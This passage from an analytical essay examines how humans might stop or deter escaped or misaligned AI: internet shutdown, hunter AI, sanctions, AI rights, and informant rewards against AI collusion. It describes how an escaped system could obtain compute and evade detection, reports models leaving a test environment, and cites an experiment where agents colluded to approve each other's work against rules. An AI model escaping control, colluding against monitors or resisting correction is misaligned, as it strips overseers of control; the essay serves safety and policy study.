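By damaging power, communications and computing, the pulse could hurt people more than the AI, especially if the AI had backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If officials knew which buildings held copies of the AI, they could cut the power there instead; otherwise, they would have to cripple whole countries based on a guess about where the copies were.

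### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the copies from spreading further and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

One option is to interfere with internet routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those carriers are outside the United States, and there is no complete published list of them. Monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find a route through smaller networks.

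Another option is to disable the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this more practical than controlling all the carriers. However, many other computers keep copies of the directory, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

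The most thorough method is to cut the physical connections. Because a few internet exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic, Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with important groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most of it. But the world has more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, so he considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

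A successful internet shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of essential infrastructure. It would contain the rogue AI but not stop it, because copies with their own weights and chips would keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet. Thinh Nguyen's claim that a complete internet shutdown would be sure to stop an agent is therefore true only of agents that rely on a remote model.

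### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. One of his two versions, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The vermin would need to break into machines and change their own code quickly enough to avoid removal. Ideally they would contain an off switch so humans could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

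"Hunter/killer AI" would search computers for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. In principle, both tools could reach any machine the rogue AI had reached. They would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But the vermin would slow down other people's computers, and a hunter that escaped human control would become another rogue AI.

It may be impossible to make a hunter AI both strong enough and safe enough, because tight restrictions could make it lose to an unrestricted opponent and loosening them could put it beyond human control. Humans could give the hunter entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to break into machines to get processing power. That advantage depends on humans still controlling most of the chips. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is the most likely of the three options to work, but he calls it highly speculative.

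Vermeer suggests combining the options by sending the hunters first, then shutting down the internet to limit the survivors, and using the pulse only as a last resort. This order makes sense because the hunters need the networks to reach their targets. But he warns that the combination might not be enough.

He is pessimistic partly because he looked only for actions that one country could take quickly and without prior agreement. He points out that governments that had planned together could instead coordinate many local and national responses. This seems more promising than any of the three global options, since each government could use its own police, courts and utilities, and could spare the buildings where it had no reason to suspect a copy.

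Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent*, are more hopeful about protecting likely targets. They argue that a superintelligence must still obey the limits of physics and mathematics, so engineers can build defences on those limits. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Even a superintelligence could not recover the message from the encrypted text alone. An attacker would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and might be caught trying. Requiring several people to approve a key's release makes persuasion harder.

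This kind of defence does not require finding the rogue AI or controlling its hardware. A reply to the RAND work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that if defences could reliably stop a superintelligence from doing harm, even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. But encryption protects only messages, and defenders would also have to protect power stations, laboratories and the people who work in them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their optimism as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

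### When nobody knows who attacked

Before choosing any of these responses, a government has to work out what it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one.

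Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to recommend a response and suggest how to prevent another attack. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

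The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a rogue AI could gain time by making its attack look Chinese.

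Real victims can face the same uncertainty. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that when OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The players thought some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines selectively, but they thought the government had little ability to do so. They also wanted a private channel to China to be set up before any crisis. In two groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify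 it, while others feared losing equipment needed for the recovery.

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. Their view is weak evidence about a real emergency, because in the scenario the agents had already spread worldwide, and a two-hour discussion cannot test a countermeasure. The finding about attribution is more useful. RAND deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, but the conflict between responding to China and responding to a rogue AI came from the participants' own reasoning, and it would arise in any crisis where both were plausible suspects.

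### What an escaped system still needs

An escaped system needs electricity and chips, and money or stolen access to get them. It also needs people to maintain and eventually replace its hardware, unless it has robots that can do this.

Electricity is the hardest of these to deny selectively. Authorities can cut power to a copy once they know where it is running, but the system may have other copies elsewhere. A general blackout would do enormous harm to people.

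Chips are a better target, particularly for the strongest models, because few companies make suitable ones and sellers can track the buyers. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai delayed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting out computing power, which suggests that chip restrictions can slow a whole company. But an escaped system would need far fewer chips to run than Z.ai needs to train new models, and the same restrictions left data centres in Asia with spare capacity. A system with a convincing false identity might be able to rent some of it.

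Stealing computing power may also be cheap. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Software companies can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and data centre owners can look for programs they did not authorise.

Humans also have some control over money, because banks can freeze accounts and cloud companies can demand proof of identity. This would barely affect a small operation, since AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 in computing. A system trying to run thousands of copies continuously would need much more money, and its payments or thefts would be easier to notice.

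People can refuse to repair servers, rent out buildings or open accounts for an AI system, but only if they know whom they are working for. A technician who replaces a broken chip has no obvious reason to ask what software the server runs, and someone offered enough money may not want to know.

Humans would probably struggle to find every copy of a system that had escaped with its weights. They have a better chance of limiting its computing power, so that it runs few copies and takes longer to do harm. That becomes much harder if a government or company shelters the system, because the host could openly provide everything the system needs. Other governments would then have to put pressure on the host.

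## How severe and how certain must a sanction be to restrain an AI system?

A sanction restrains an AI system only if the system expects to do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. Three outcomes matter: what the system gets if it complies (C), what it gets if it defects successfully (S), and what it has left if it defects and the enforcer punishes it (F). If q is the probability of punishment, defecting is worth (1 − q)S + qF on average. Complying is worth more when

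q > (S − C) / (S − F).

Suppose that complying is worth 10 to a system, successful defection 30 and punished defection 0. To deter defection, the enforcer must punish more than two-thirds of defections. If successful defection were worth 300, it would have to punish about 97 percent of them. Punishment requires every step of enforcement to succeed, so the chance of punishment can be much lower than the chance of detection.

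Nobody knows these numbers for a real AI system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same choice without numbers, saying that an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option. He points out that the comparison depends on the system's opportunities and also on its motives, including how much it wants power and how much it dislikes the means of getting it and the consequences of failure. Two systems facing the same sanction could therefore behave differently. The formula still shows what an enforcer can change. Harsher punishment lowers F, better treatment of obedient systems raises C, and tighter security lowers both S and the chance of getting it.

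### Graduated sanctions

If an enforcer deletes a system for any breach, a system that has committed a small breach has no reason to avoid a larger one. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a government AI that has a legal duty to defend its people, obeys 99 percent of the time and faces "digital execution" when it disobeys. Once such a system has broken its duty, it loses nothing more by falsifying its records or attacking the people who come to switch it off.

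A provider can match the penalty to the offence by cutting a system's compute. It might cut the allocation by 5 percent for failing to log an action, by half for hiding one, and entirely for attacking a rival. The system would then still have compute left to lose after a minor offence, and the provider could restore what it had cut if the accusation proved false. Capping a building's electricity is less precise and works best where only one system runs at the site.

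Graduated penalties fail if the system expects to lose everything anyway. The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this is the normal position of a misaligned AI under current law. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will and has a commercial reason to do so, because a model that shares 80 percent of the owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 percent. If the system expects nothing from complying (C) and nothing from being punished (F), both values are zero, and the probability q would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Salib and Goldstein compare this to threatening a further penalty against someone who already faces execution.

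Their argument is strongest for a system that expects to be replaced soon. A system that expects to run for another two years, and can achieve some of its goals in that time, still has something to lose.

### Why deletion may not deter

If other copies keep working on the system's goal after one is deleted, F rises. In the first example above, an increase in F from 0 to 8 raises the required probability of punishment from 67 to 91 percent. The enforcer can lower the required probability again by finding more of the copies or by taking the compute they share.

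A system may also care about a result but not about surviving to see it. Such a system would still have a reason to avoid deletion if nobody else would finish the job, but it would lose that reason if a successor had the same goal. A system that cares only about its current task has even less reason to avoid sanctions. It loses nothing it values if it is deleted or given less compute after the task is finished, so only a sanction that interrupts the task can deter it.

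Deleting an AI system can be worthwhile even if the threat of deletion did not deter it, because deletion stops that copy from doing further harm. Prison can likewise protect the public from someone who was not afraid of being sent there.

Carlsmith is wary of punishing AI systems at all. He thinks some of them may matter morally, in which case punishment should at least meet the standards of proportion and humanity that people apply to one another. He also fears a world in which powerful agents routinely threaten one another, because carrying out a threat means making things worse by someone else's standards for no other benefit. He does not count every unwelcome act as a threat, and he distinguishes retraining a system to correct it from hurting it mainly because it would hate the result.

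This distinction leaves an enforcer many options. Cutting a dangerous system's compute limits what it can do, regardless of how the system views the sanction. Inventing an outcome the system would find worse than deletion serves only to create fear, and would be reckless against a system that might one day be stronger than the enforcer.

### How much leverage humans need

The deterrence condition concerns a single decision. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what, over the longer term, would make an AI that cares nothing for humans leave them enough to live as well as they did before AI.

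The model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and the AI, which gets 1 − x. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it can produce from each unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help, from 0 (complete dependence on humans) to 1 (no dependence). The cost of conflict, γ, is the damage humans can do to the AI if the two sides fail to agree, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

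Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans hold everything and s is 1. AI raises s, so humans can be as well off as before with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If AI makes human resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of the total.

The AI accepts an agreement if it gets more than it would by refusing. If it agrees, it keeps 1 − x of the resources and uses them at full productivity. If it refuses, it takes everything but produces only θ of its full output, and human retaliation destroys a further γ, which leaves θ − γ. It therefore accepts any share for humans smaller than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need a share larger than x_h, so a satisfactory agreement is possible only if

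x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

This is the core of Mohseni's Proposition 1. The right-hand side measures human leverage, which comes from what the AI would lose without human help (1 − θ) and what humans could destroy (γ).

Mohseni assumes that γ is no larger than θ, so humans cannot destroy more than the AI could produce alone. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because human workers and institutions need some minimum share to keep functioning, and below that minimum the AI loses their help. Suppose the minimum is 0.3, θ is 0.8 and γ is 0.05. Human leverage is 0.25, well above an x_h of 0.1. But the AI will not give up 0.3 for help worth so little to it, and if it does without the help, it will give up at most 0.0625 to avoid a conflict, which leaves humans below their old standard of living. When θ reaches 1, the minimum no longer matters, and the condition that γ be greater than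 x_h is both necessary and sufficient.

Humans and an AI may also fail to reach an agreement that benefits both sides even when one is possible. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values for a case with no cost of conflict. Such an agreement was possible in 62 percent of the combinations, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent, because a patient or quick AI can often push humans towards the least they would accept. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not real-world probabilities.

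### When the same damage stops being enough

Suppose that s is 10, so x_h is 0.1, and that humans can always do damage worth 5 units of the AI's output. That damage is a quarter of everything the AI could produce if κ = 20, but only a twentieth if κ = 100.

| Capability (κ) | Independence (θ) | Cost of conflict (γ) | Leverage (1 − θ + γ) | Above x_h = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
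| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |

Humans have the same weapons and can do the same damage in the top two rows, but in the second row the AI has so much to gain that it would rather accept the damage than give up a tenth of the resources. In the bottom row, the AI still needs humans for a tenth of its output, which gives them enough leverage to restrain it, provided that the minimum share for human institutions is below 0.15.

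For a fully independent AI, sanctions are sufficient only if κ is less than s multiplied by the damage humans can do. With s = 10 and damage of 5, they stop being sufficient when κ reaches 50. Humans can postpone that point by becoming able to do more damage or productive enough to live well on less. If s rose to 25, humans would need only 4 percent of the resources, and damage of 5 would again be sufficient at κ = 100.

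In the example, the damage is certain. If humans could inflict it only half the time, an AI that weighs outcomes by their probability would treat γ as half as large. That would still be enough to restrain it at κ = 20, but not at κ = 25 or above. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an imperfectly reliable off switch can make conflict less attractive.

They also suggest punishing an AI without having to find it. An automatic retaliation system like the Cold War's "dead hand" could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. The AI might lose a great deal, while people could keep using ordinary computers. This would avoid the problem of hidden copies, but chips already in use would keep running, so the loss would build up slowly. It would also punish AI systems that had obeyed the rules, giving them less reason to keep obeying.

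Mohseni points out that an AI that holds back only because of γ would do better if humans did not exist. It would therefore have a permanent incentive to find and disable whatever humans could use against it. But an AI that still depends on human work has a reason to keep the workers, even if it would prefer not to have an enforcer.

### Sanctions on a whole population

Sanctions can also work on systems that do not respond to threats. Developers copy, modify and retire AI models, so a population of AI systems changes even if no individual system does. Mohseni models a population in which each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. If the enforcer detects a misaligned variant with probability q and removes a fraction σ of its resources, the variant loses a fraction σq on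 average. Misaligned variants spread when σq is less than the share that aligned variants leave to humans.

If that share is 0.2, aligned variants keep 80 percent of their resources. An enforcer that takes half of a misaligned variant's resources (σ = 0.5) has to detect more than 40 percent of such variants to keep them from spreading. If it takes everything, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If it takes only 15 percent, even perfect detection isn't enough, because misaligned variants would still keep 85 percent.

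Weak enforcement at least slows the spread of misaligned variants. When the enforcer takes half of what it finds but detects only 30 percent of misaligned variants, they keep 85 percent on average, while aligned variants keep 80 percent. In Mohseni's equations, misaligned variants that start at 1 percent of the population then take four times as long to reach half of it as they would without enforcement. Humans could use the extra time to improve detection.

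Policing of misaligned AI systems must be stricter when aligned ones leave more for humans. If aligned variants left humans 40 percent instead of 20 percent, an enforcer that takes half would have to detect more than 80 percent of misaligned variants. Humans could make enforcement easier by asking for less, down to the share they need to live well.

Deletion looks more useful here than it did as a deterrent. A system that is indifferent to deletion may ignore the threat, but it leaves no descendants if the enforcer deletes every copy. Missed copies lower σ, the fraction of the variant's total resources that the enforcer removes. Deleting one of ten equal-sized copies gives a σ of only 0.1. Detection could also become less reliable if the monitors are AI systems that may be misaligned.

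### How realistic are the assumptions?

The table above assumes that the AI stands to gain more as it becomes more capable. Suppose instead that its goal is worth at most 20 units to it, however capable it becomes. Damage worth 5 units would then always be at least a quarter of what it could gain, so sanctions would not weaken as its capability grew. Such an AI might also have resources it didn't need and could leave to humans at no loss to itself.

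Mohseni relies on this premise of insatiable goals mainly for a separate claim, that an AI must be almost perfectly aligned once humans have no leverage. In the sweep, near-perfect alignment was necessary in about 42 percent of combinations when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and in none when it did not. One reason to expect insatiable goals is that more resources help with almost any open-ended project, but Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false. Developers have some influence over whether a system's goals are insatiable, and a system whose goal is to complete a bounded task well is easier to restrain than one whose goal is to do as much as possible.

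Modest goals would not remove every conflict. The model mainly measures human welfare, and humans could be well off without having the power to punish anyone. In an extension, Mohseni supposes that humans also value the ability to correct the AI. Even an AI with limited goals will then leave humans better off than before only if it cares about them to some extent. The more likely humans are to use their power to correct the AI, the more it must care about them, because it gives up more by accepting effective oversight than by accepting oversight that rarely changes anything.

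In the bargaining results, Mohseni also treats all AI systems as one party. This may be reasonable for copies of one model with the same goal, and Salib and Goldstein defend a similar simplification on that ground. They add that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others, leaving only one important actor. That now looks less likely than several AI parties, because several leading developers are releasing competing models. A sanction on one system could then harm it more than γ indicates, because rivals could take its customers and compute while it was weakened. Mohseni treats humanity as one party too, although the people who control chips or data centres may have far more leverage than everyone else.

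The selection result assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. This assumption fits most AI systems in 2026 poorly, because they do not own anything. Developers decide which models to train and retire, and customers decide which to use, so a model that kept resources for itself would probably be replaced by a more useful one. Mohseni counts such decisions as sanctions, which keeps the formal model consistent but makes σ and q depend on ordinary commercial judgement. The assumption would better fit an escaped system that steals or rents its own computers, or a system with legal rights to earn and keep money.

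The prediction that leverage will shrink rests on Mohseni's assumption that θ rises and γ falls as AI systems become more capable. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would raise θ towards 1, while new kinds of work that only humans could do would hold it down. The inequality gives the consequences in both cases, but it can't be used to predict which will happen.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

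Salib and Goldstein propose making compliance more valuable instead of making punishment harsher. They would give capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights without being human or sharing everyone's goals.

Their argument starts from a game between humans and a misaligned AI under present law. Each side can attack (try to disempower the other permanently) or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

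A right not to be deleted would solve the problem only if there were enough value to share and the AI believed the promise. With the numbers above, humans could treat the AI well enough to give it 1,500 while keeping 3,500 for themselves, and the AI would rather obey than start a war worth 1,000. But if attacking alone were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The promise would also be hard to believe, because every improvement in the AI's treatment would reduce the humans' own payoff and they could later reverse it.

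Trade differs because it can make both sides better off. Salib gives an example to Daniel Filan in episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Without contract law, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for an honest trade, so a sensible seller never delivers. If a court can make the buyer pay damages and costs, the payoff from cheating falls to 2, and both sides trade honestly without needing to go to court.

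Humans and an AI cannot use a contract to rule out war, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. They can make small, enforceable bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's simple model, each successful trade is worth 4 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 10. One trade is worth less than an attack, but three are worth 12, so an AI that expects many more trades has a reason not to attack.

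Trade also gives the enforcer more to take away. A court could fine an AI, or ban it from certain kinds of business as it might ban a dishonest lawyer. In the deterrence condition, C is now well above F, which leaves room between them for penalties of different sizes. Salib and Goldstein would set a fine by how far the offence helped the AI towards becoming ungovernable, even if the offence had not yet hurt anyone. An AI that secretly improved its own abilities could therefore face a heavy fine for an apparently harmless act.

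They would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how the AI uses its compute and not buying weapons or political influence. They would also withhold some rights that humans have, including privacy and reproduction, because an AI that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber people.

Carlsmith also favours rewarding cooperation but sees practical difficulties. Humans may not know what a misaligned AI wants, and the AI may not believe their offers, especially since researchers have already made false offers to AI systems in experiments. He expects rewards to work best on goals that a small amount of resources can satisfy and on weaker systems, since a much stronger AI could take the reward for itself.

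### What happens when trade is no longer worth much

Under this scheme, an AI could use its earnings to become too strong to punish. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack at once, so granting them would at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends heavily on their model of the world without rights. If ordinary security could have contained the AI for years, letting it accumulate property might make it dangerous sooner.

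Mohseni raises a different objection, that trade keeps the peace only while future trade is worth more to the AI than defecting, and the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if human help became so marginal that each trade was worth 1 to the AI instead of 4, it would take more than ten trades to outweigh an attack worth 10, and if trades were worth nothing, no number of them would be enough.

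Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to remain valuable for a long time, even if AI systems become better at every task. An AI with limited computing power would still gain by leaving less valuable work, such as maintaining servers, to humans while it did something more important. Mohseni agrees that this comparative advantage would keep θ below 1 but points out that humans need more than that. If their work adds 5 percent to the AI's output and they need 10 percent of all resources to live as well as before, trade alone will not support them. Sanctions would have to supply the rest, which requires a γ greater than 0.05.

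Salib and Goldstein's position is closer to Mohseni's than it first appears. They accept that private-law rights will do little good once human comparative advantage runs out, and they exclude AI systems powerful enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They differ from Mohseni mostly on how long human work will remain valuable enough to matter. As long as it does, contracts and sanctions support each other, because contracts give an AI something to lose and depend on a court that can take it away.

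Mohseni doubts that humans could keep control of the court. If a law still binds AI systems after humans have lost their leverage, either another AI must be enforcing it or the systems must have some internal constraint that makes them obey. In the first case, human welfare would depend on whether the AI enforcer cared about humans.

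## How could rivalry among AI systems help humans enforce?

Mohseni's bargaining results treat all AI systems as one party, but a human enforcer may face several systems that want different things. One system might warn humans about a plot by the others. Two systems that need human help might bid against each other for it. Some might catch defections that no human would notice. Humans don't have to be more capable than the AI systems for any of this, but they do have to keep their side of a bargain.

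### Informing on a plot

AI systems that plot together against the enforcer must all keep the plot secret. Any member can reveal the plan and name the others, which would let humans detect the plot early and attribute it correctly. Humans can try to get this information by offering rewards, such as the memory and processing power Brin proposed giving to whistleblowing systems.

Competition authorities already use rivalry among companies to expose cartels. Many countries offer full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so a member that waits risks losing immunity to another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the result a "race to confess". In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2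 billion. Companies that cooperated later only had their fines reduced.

Suppose five AI systems plan to seize a prize worth 1 and split it equally. Each gets 0.2 if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails. Humans promise 0.15 to the first system that informs, and the systems think there is a 90 percent chance that humans will keep the promise. Informing is then worth 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. If the plot has a 50 percent chance of success, joining it is worth only 0.10, so a system does better by informing. If the plot has a 90 percent chance, joining is worth 0.18, so a system does better by joining. The two choices are worth the same when the plot has a 67.5 percent chance of success.

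A little distrust can make informing a better choice than joining the plot. Suppose the plot has a 90 percent chance of success if nobody informs, but each system thinks each of its four partners has a 10 percent chance of informing. The chance that all four stay silent is then about 66 percent, which lowers the plot's overall chance of success to 59 percent and the value of joining to about 0.118. A system that can inform first should now do so, and its partners can make the same calculation.

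The number of plotters also matters, because a reward that breaks up a large conspiracy may be far too small to break up a pair. With ten plotters, each would get only 0.1 from a successful plot, so each would do better by informing even if success were certain. With two, each would get 0.5 and would do better by informing only if the plot's chance of success were below 27 percent.

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish, superintelligent systems. Drexler is an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, and the essay adapts a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thinks collusion is fragile when:

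- many systems would have to take part;
- the plot fails unless all of them do;
- the systems have different histories and conflicting objectives;
- they can communicate only through a few narrow channels;
- each makes a single decision that the others can barely observe, so they cannot repay loyalty or punish betrayal;
- they do not share knowledge of their situation.

Drexler argues that ordinary engineering already favours most of these conditions. To get good answers, a designer would have several different systems propose solutions and several others look for mistakes. These critics don't need to betray anyone, because finding mistakes is their job. For a large project, humans would choose between competing plans with the help of competing advisers. Specialised agents would then do the work while other systems checked budgets, milestones and compliance with the law.

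Drexler claims only that designers can build AI systems that police one another, not that any collection of them will do so. His case is strongest for the systems he has in mind, which answer a series of separate questions and learn no more about their circumstances than each task requires, and weaker for agents that remember past dealings and exchange messages freely. Brin's scheme works against one of Drexler's conditions because it gives each system a permanent identity, which lets systems recognise old partners, return favours and punish informers. Humans might avoid this by keeping a private register of true identities and giving the systems changing pseudonyms to use with one another. Idowu and colleagues discuss rotating identities of this kind, though a capable system might still recognise a partner by its behaviour.

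An experiment on memory supports part of Drexler's case. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of AI agents check each other's programming work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the full record of how the partner had done it. These records were far too long to send, so an agent that obeyed the rules had to reject everything. But the agents earned 10 points whenever their verdict matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

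Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, just after collusion had formed, and resumed them under different conditions. When told that the rewards had ended, the pairs still colluded in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories as the rewards ended, collusion stopped completely in all three models. When Cahyono erased only one of their past messages, their private reflections or the reasons given for verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased material.

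Drexler therefore seems right that systems without a history are less likely to collude. But agents also use their memories for legitimate work, so frequent resets would make them less useful. The collusion in this experiment was also mild, since the agents were ignoring a rule they could not satisfy. The experiment is poor evidence of how systems would behave in a plot to seize power, where each would risk much more.

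Plotters can also take precautions against informers. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a reward scheme for groups of robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Each machine pays a deposit when it joins the group, and the operator can use the deposits to reward machines that report collusion. The researchers expect plotters to demand their own collateral as proof of loyalty. In the five-system example, collateral of 0.05 that an informer would forfeit lowers the value of informing from 0.135 to 0.085. Joining the plot is then worth more than informing, even if the plot has only a 50 percent chance of success.

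Plotters might also work out who informed on them and retaliate. Liu and colleagues address this with encrypted reports and ring signatures, which prove that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. Idowu and colleagues describe another remedy, which Banerjee proposed for pricing algorithms. The authority guarantees the income of the first seller to leave a cartel and cut its price, but pays only if the others try to punish that seller by cutting theirs. In theory, the sellers then race to leave, and the authority never has to pay.

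Rewards also give systems a reason to accuse innocent rivals, or to collude, keep the profits and then report their partners. Liu and colleagues propose that informers put down a deposit, which they would lose if the report proved false. If a false accusation has a 10 percent chance of fooling the humans, a reward of 0.15 makes lying worth 0.015 on average, and a deposit of 0.02 is enough to make it unprofitable. Deposits don't prevent systems from taking turns to collude and report, which Idowu and colleagues warn about. To prevent that, humans would have to pay less for late reports and make sure that informing was never the most profitable thing a system could do.

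Liu and colleagues report that their scheme suppressed collusion both in simulations and among real machines, with performance close to that of a group that never colluded. But they assume that each machine rationally pursues its own payoff. Idowu and colleagues point out that a system may have learned to collude in training without a concept of collusion, in which case it would not know it had anything to confess. Some agents in Cahyono's experiment do seem to have recognized the problem, since they noted in their private reasoning that they lacked the required record and then accepted the work anyway.

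Even when an informer is honest and well informed, humans still have to check the report, stop the other plotters and deliver the reward. The 90 percent in the example therefore depends on human strength as well as honesty, because an informer gets nothing if the plot succeeds despite the warning. If the systems put this figure at 60 percent, informing would be worth only 0.09, and joining would be worth more at even odds. More capable plotters could make informing less attractive by improving the plot's chances and by making humans less likely to survive to deliver the reward.

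Liu and colleagues assume that the human operator is honest, because a dishonest one could damage the system directly without anyone's collusion. They still use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, so that the operator cannot withhold a reward. This could work for money or computing time, although someone would still have to judge whether the report was true. But no smart contract can stop a developer from retraining the informer a year later. An AI system that most wants to keep its present goals would care more about a promise not to retrain it than about any payment, but it might not believe the promise. A law protecting informers and a public record of promises kept would make the promise more believable.

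### Bidding for human help

Rivalry could also help humans before anyone breaks a rule. An AI system that needs human workers, institutions or infrastructure will offer something in exchange for them. If it is the only buyer and bargains hard, it may offer little more than the least humans would accept. If a second AI system wants the same help, humans can ask each for a better offer.

Mohseni calculates how far this bidding can go. Suppose that humans can work with only one of several AI systems. The winner operates at full productivity and keeps whatever share of the resources it has not promised to humans. If humans get a share x, the winner produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. A loser works without humans and produces κθ, where θ is its independence. An AI system gains by raising its bid as long as winning is better than losing, so the bids rise until

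κ(1 − x) = κθ, or x = 1 − θ.

If the systems could produce 60 percent of their full output alone (θ = 0.6), humans would get 40 percent of the resources. At 95 percent, humans would get 5 percent. Capability cancels out of the equation, so a system that becomes ten times as capable but no less independent has no reason to offer a larger share. Two serious bidders are enough to reach the limit, and adding a hundred more would not raise it.

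In the earlier example, humans needed 10 percent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. An offer of 40 percent would leave them far better off, and 5 percent would leave them worse off. Bidding could therefore protect humans until the systems' independence reached 0.9. If human institutions needed 30 percent to keep functioning, bidding would fail to protect them at an independence of 0.7. Competition can raise the share that AI systems offer for human help, but only while they need that help.

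Mohseni warns that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party rather than as separate bidders. Bidders with different owners could also agree in advance to keep their offers low. Suppose two systems, each with an independence of 0.6, take turns winning with an offer of 10 percent. The winner keeps 90 percent of full output and the loser gets 60 percent. If the loser secretly offered 11 percent, it would win and keep 89 percent, so it has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

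Humans can design auctions to encourage this kind of cheating. Idowu and colleagues recount the argument that open auctions with rising bids help cartels, because members can signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can quietly make a better offer and win before the others notice. The systems could still retaliate in the next auction, so humans would do better to hold a few large auctions than many small ones with the same bidders.

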